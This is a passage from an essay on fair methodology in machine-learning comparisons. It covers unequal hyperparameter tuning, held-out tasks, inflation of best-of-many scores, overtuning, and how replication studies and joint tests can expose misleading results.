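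Researchers can use the same rules to test claims that a method needs less tuning. Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, tested optimizers that set their own learning rate. With the default settings from the literature, these optimizers did poorly. After a search for settings that worked across all tasks, the best of them did slightly worse than NAdamW tuned with the same kind of search.

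Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, measured more directly how much effort tuning takes. They tried 100 configurations of each of four optimizers on nine tasks. An optimizer scores 1 if it reaches the target just as the time limit expires, and higher if it gets there sooner. DiLoCo here combines ordinary AdamW steps with a second, slower update, and AdEMAMix adds a long-term average of gradients to AdamW.

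| Optimizer | Hyperparameters searched | Share of configurations scoring 0.2 or less | Best single configuration for all tasks | Best configuration for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 4 | 1% | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| NAdamW | 3 | 70% | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 5 | 71% | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 85% | 0.58 | 1.40 |

DiLoCo had the highest expected score for users with five tries or fewer, because almost none of its configurations failed. With more tries, NAdamW and Muon overtook it. NAdamW was best if one configuration had to serve all nine tasks, and Muon was clearly best if users could tune for each task. The scores in the last column are probably somewhat too high for all four, since each is the best of 100 runs. The number of hyperparameters doesn't fully explain the differences, because DiLoCo had one more than NAdamW but failed far less often.

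The 2026 self-tuning leaderboard had fixed rules, but one entry's name was still misleading. The entry, called AdEMAMix, came second out of 13. It phased in AdEMAMix's new component, a long-term average, over 500,000 steps, while the tasks called for only about 8,000 to 113,000. The average hardly took effect, so the entry was really a well-tuned AdamW. A version that did use the average came twelfth.

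Muon had two entries on the same leaderboard, which scored 0.42 and 0.28. Kasimbeg and colleagues tested the differences between them one at a time. Moving to another software framework added 0.012, dividing the matrix work between GPUs added 0.017, and better hyperparameters added 0.109. Muon's rank also depended on the targets. The better entry ranked sixth under the official targets, but it often missed them narrowly, and it ranked first when Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 12% easier.

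## What held-out tasks and independent replication catch

Researchers can give both methods the same tuning budget and still choose tasks that suit one of them or report a lucky score. Held-out tests protect against both problems to some extent. They protect only weakly against unequal tuning, which replicators can't reliably expose without tuning both methods again.

### Three levels of held-out testing

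| Test | Main fault it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the same task | a score that was high by luck | unequal tuning, a convenient choice of task |
| A task nobody used during development | settings and tricks that work only on the development tasks | unequal tuning, a held-out task that suits one side |
| A task that outsiders choose once the method is final | a test picked to suit the method | unequal tuning, the outsiders' own preferences |

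New examples are a fair check only if neither side uses them for tuning. Fregonara and colleagues found that tuning by test score gave a statistically detectable advantage after about three settings on MRPC and about 13 on CIFAR-10.

A held-out task reduces the effect of unequal tuning but doesn't remove it. Consider again two equally good methods, one with 20 tries and the other with one, where the extra tries give a lead of 3.7 points on the development task. If none of this lead is luck, and a setting's quality on the held-out task has a correlation of 0.5 with its quality on the development task, then half the lead, about 1.9 points, carries over. A reader who sees that gain on a held-out task will probably credit the method, although the whole gain comes from the extra tries.

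A held-out task can also favor the same method as the development task did, for the same reason. If researchers develop a debate method on stories that the judge cannot read, then test it on a second collection of such stories, they will confirm an advantage that depends on hiding the text.

The organizers of the first AlgoPerf competition for optimizers created six altered tasks, for example with a different activation function or normalization layer, only after entrants could no longer change their submissions. An optimizer that failed an altered task lost its score on the original one. In the track with outside tuning, this cancelled seven scores, about 8%. But when Kasimbeg and colleagues recalculated the leaderboard without the altered tasks, two entries swapped places and little else changed. They caution that the prospect of unseen tasks may have discouraged entrants from overfitting.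 The altered tasks also closely resembled the originals, so passing them is only modest evidence that an optimizer will work on very different tasks.

### How far the best score exaggerates

The more candidates researchers try, the more the best score tends to overstate the winner's true quality. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated candidates of equal quality on a test of 500 questions. With a single candidate, the reported score was right on average. With 50, the highest score was too high by 4.29 points on average, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval around it contained the true value in only 49.3% of trials. In the remaining trials, the whole interval lay above the true value. Adding error bars to a best score does not correct it, because the intervals are wide enough but centered on a score inflated by selection.

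An earlier remedy was to give the baseline as many tries as the model. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, looked at tests so hard that models did little better than guessing. The usual baseline there is the expected accuracy of one random guesser, which is 50% on yes-or-no questions. They argued that the best of $t$ prompts should be compared with the best of $t$ random guessers. The best guesser's expected accuracy follows from the formula that Dodge and colleagues used for the expected best score after a given number of tries.

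With 100 yes-or-no questions and ten prompts, the baseline rises from 50% to 57.5%. With 1,000 questions, raising it that far would take more than 10,000 prompts.

Yauney and Mimno tested six models of about 7 billion parameters on 16 tasks, trying 200 prompts on most of them. The best prompt beat the usual baseline in 255 of 288 experiments, but 56 of those (22%) did not beat the stronger baseline. That share is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small even then and had been compressed to make the tasks harder. In two sets of published results with better scores and only ten prompts per task, 3.3% and 6.0% of the above-chance results did not beat the stronger baseline. This baseline is also somewhat too strict, because it assumes independent guessers, and one model's answers to similar prompts are related. It remains useful for small, difficult tests, but it can only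 show that a method beats guessing, and most disputes are about which of two methods is better.

### Correcting the winner's score

Zhang and colleagues propose a correction called SIREN for this harder question. It applies to a system whose developers have tried many prompts and kept a shortlist:

1. Stop tuning and fix the shortlist.
2. Take questions that played no part in the tuning and split them at random into two halves.
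3. Score every prompt on the first half and give each a weight that rises with its score.
4. Use those weights to average the prompts' scores on the second half.
5. Repeat this for ten random splits and average the results.

Within each split, the questions used to choose the weights are separate from those used to measure the result. Resampling then gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the choice of weights and the scores.

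They tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with eleven open models, two tuning programs and four tuning budgets, for a total of 176 comparisons. The question in each comparison was whether tuning had improved on the default prompt. The table shows the number of correct verdicts under two definitions of the right answer.

| Way of reporting the tuned score | Correct, if the truth is the score of SIREN's weighted mixture | Correct, if each rule has its own target |
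|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 109 of 176 | 165 of 176 |
| Choose on one half, score on the other | 121 | 126 |
| The same, averaged over ten splits | 135 | 148 |
| SIREN | 167 | 165 |

Under the first definition, using the uncorrected highest score gave the wrong winner in 67 comparisons (38%). But this definition favors SIREN, because the reference is the expected result of SIREN's weighting. The weights were also nearly equal (a prompt with 40% accuracy got only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 30%), so the reference was close to the score of an average prompt on the shortlist. The best prompt may have a real advantage over the average one, which the first definition counts as an error.

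When Zhang and colleagues compared each rule with the quantity it was meant to estimate, the highest score and SIREN were each wrong 11 times (6%). This check probably understates the role of luck, because it treated each prompt's score on the available questions as its true quality. The simulation with equal candidates is better evidence that a correction is needed, because the best and average prompts in it are equally good and any lead is due to luck. Someone who will use the highest-scoring prompt needs an estimate for that prompt and has little use for the average of a shortlist.

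### When tuning makes a method worse

Besides inflating a score, a noisy search can select a worse setting than one it had already found. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning. Let $\lambda^*_t$ be the setting with the lowest validation error after $t$ tries, and let $\text{test}(\lambda)$ be a setting's error on new data. They measure

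$$\text{relative overtuning}=\frac{\text{test}(\lambda^*_t)-m_t}{\text{test}(\lambda^*_1)-m_t},\qquad m_t=\min_{t'\le t}\text{test}(\lambda^*_{t'})$$

Suppose the default setting has an error of 20% on new data. The search first moves to a setting with 15%, then to one that looks better on the validation data but has 17% on new data. It has lost 2 of the 5 points it had gained, so relative overtuning is 0.4. If it instead ends at 21%, the value is 1.2. Any value above 1 means the selected setting is worse than the default.

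Schneider and colleagues measured overtuning in seven public collections of tuning runs. Their figures exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning never improved the test score by at least 0.001, where the measure is unstable or undefined. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning. In about 10%, the selected setting did worse on new data than the default or the first one tried. Some of the excluded runs may also have ended below the default, so the share among all runs is uncertain. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than 15% of the runs ended up worse than they began.

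Overtuning was more common with small datasets and with a single validation split. Repeating the validation over many splits reduced it considerably but required training more models. More tuning attempts made overtuning more likely, although this effect levelled off.

The most important finding for method comparisons is that flexible methods overtuned more than simple ones. In the collection that Schneider and colleagues studied most closely, boosted decision trees and a neural network overtuned much more than a regularized linear model. Giving both methods the same number of tuning tries on a small validation set can therefore hurt a flexible method more than its simple baseline. Researchers can detect the worst cases with one extra run, by also testing the default setting on the held-out data.

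### Rerunning, reimplementing and re-tuning

Researchers disagree on what to call a repeated experiment. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) counts a reimplementation that follows the original set-up as reproducibility, whereas *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) counts writing new code as replicability. The Association for Computing Machinery distinguishes reproducibility from replicability by whether the second team uses the same experimental set-up, according to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023). None of these definitions requires checking how each method was tuned, so a study can satisfy any of them without discovering unequal tuning.

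Rerunning a paper's code can show that the published numbers were wrong or depended on a lucky random seed, or that the method does not run as described, as happened with ICM. But if the code sets a poor learning rate for the baseline, anyone who reruns it will get the same poor baseline.

Reimplementing the method from its description can also expose a result that came from a bug or an undocumented detail. This takes a lot of work, and *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* calls such studies highly neglected. However, reimplementers who use the original paper's settings will also repeat any poor choice of learning rate for the baseline.

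To find out whether the baseline lost because of its settings, the second team has to search for good settings for both methods, as Melis, Dyer and Blunsom did for the LSTM. Running a poor setting with more random seeds is no substitute, because it only measures that setting's score more precisely. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of algorithms that learn how to act, reports that scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of combinations of algorithm and dataset.

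Retraining a baseline can reverse a result, even without a new hyperparameter search. Public collections of trained vision models list each model's accuracy, which researchers can use as a baseline to save time. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) compares such stored scores with those of 19 freshly trained reference models. On average, about a fifth of the gain over a stored score remained when measured against the retrained model, and one apparent gain of 9.0 points became a loss of 3.9. The largest apparent gains tended to come from the stored scores furthest from the retrained ones, so a researcher who looks for the biggest improvement will tend to find the worst baselines. The one-fifth figure comes from a single set-up and may be quite different elsewhere.

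Retuning the baseline can also support the new method. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), AI agents tried to improve on 20 published methods for scientific problems. Ten of the original papers had used only fixed settings for their methods, so the agents' gains might have come from better tuning. To check, the researchers ran the same agent with the same 12 hours and eight GPUs but let it change only hyperparameters. The restricted agent scored well below the unrestricted one on every benchmark tested this way, so most of the gain came from other changes.

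### The replicators' own bias and skill

A second team can also make an unfair comparison. It may want to debunk the method and stop tuning as soon as the method loses, or it may lack experience. Hyperparameters explained most of the gap between the two Muon entries that Kasimbeg and colleagues compared, so even an honest sceptic would have underrated Muon by using the weaker settings.

Replicators can also lean toward confirming a paper. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) contains instructions for AI agents that repeat published experiments. The agents must not pick a seed, stopping point or budget because it gives the expected result, and they score better for an honest failure than for a forced match. But if an agent finds no difference between two conditions where the paper reported one, it must assume that its own set-up is wrong and fix it. That assumption is often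 right, but an agent that looks for mistakes only when it disagrees with the paper will confirm some false results.

Replicators can limit this freedom by deciding in advance what counts as success. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) repeats an experiment in which editing a language model's weights had raised its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 40.2 points. On 13 November 2026, before the first run, the replicator wrote that the result would count as replicated if the gain was at least 20 points and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero, and as partly replicated if the gain was smaller but still significant. The replicator also logged later changes to the protocol with dates and reasons. The rule compares the edited model only with the unedited one, so even a clear success would not show that editing is better than another method given the same effort.

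### Joint tests and complete records

The evaluator's lack of skill with a method matters less if the method's supporters submit its configuration. AlgoPerf, which had ten teams in its first competition, works this way, so a losing team can't easily blame someone else for choosing bad settings. The ranking still depends partly on the teams, because a method with skilled and well-funded supporters will be better tuned. Task choice mattered little in that competition, since the winners stayed the same in all but one case when Kasimbeg and colleagues left out one task at a time.

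Critics and authors can also design a test together, in what researchers call an adversarial collaboration. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) proposes that the two sides first agree on what evidence or argument would answer the critic's objection and what would show that the theory needs revision. Its examples include disputes about ordinary language, envy and coercion in psychiatry, but none come from machine learning.

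The closest thing to such a collaboration in the alignment disputes was probably a small exchange over ICM, in which the original researchers confirmed the hyperparameters their critics were using. A joint test of SAE steering would need much more agreement. Before seeing any results, both sides would have to settle the list of concepts, the judge model, how to average its scores, how many labelled examples and hours of tuning each method may use, and how large a difference counts as a win.

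Keeping complete records of the settings and tasks tried is easier, because rivals don't have to cooperate. A reader who knows the number of tries can estimate how much luck inflated the best score, and a reader who sees every task can check whether the reported ones are typical. Yauney and Mimno found such records rare in a sample of 20 papers from a 2023 conference. Three of the papers reported the highest accuracy over several prompts, and only one of those three reported how many times it had used the validation data.

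*Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), guidelines from a network of researchers on automatic algorithm selection and tuning, also recommends that authors tune the baseline as carefully as their own method and choose benchmarks to fit the research question. Outsiders cannot check whether authors followed such rules. Authors may forget informal trials from the first months of a project, or leave out a task on which the method failed.

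### When a quick verdict is enough

These precautions take time and compute. Scoring one entry in AlgoPerf's track with outside tuning took about 3,469 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, or 145 days if only one machine is available. The altered tasks added engineering work and delay, since nobody could create them until the entries were final. Kasimbeg and colleagues concluded that the altered tasks were probably not worth the effort and proposed replacing all six with one or two additional ordinary tasks. That may be reasonable for a benchmark that already covers eight tasks, but many alignment papers use far fewer, and for them an unseen task would probably reveal more.

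A rough comparison is good enough for deciding whether to spend another week on an idea, because the researcher can easily change course. But it is a poor basis for abandoning a whole line of research, because the people who might discover the mistake will have moved on to other work. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* suggests 25 to 50 settings per method as a practical compromise, compared with the 200 used in the study. Even then, a search often finds good settings long before the ranking of the algorithms stabilizes.

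Researchers can save about half of the work by re-tuning only the method that lost, giving it as many tries as the winner had. If it still loses, unequal tuning is no longer a good explanation for the result. If it catches up on fresh data, the original conclusion no longer holds.
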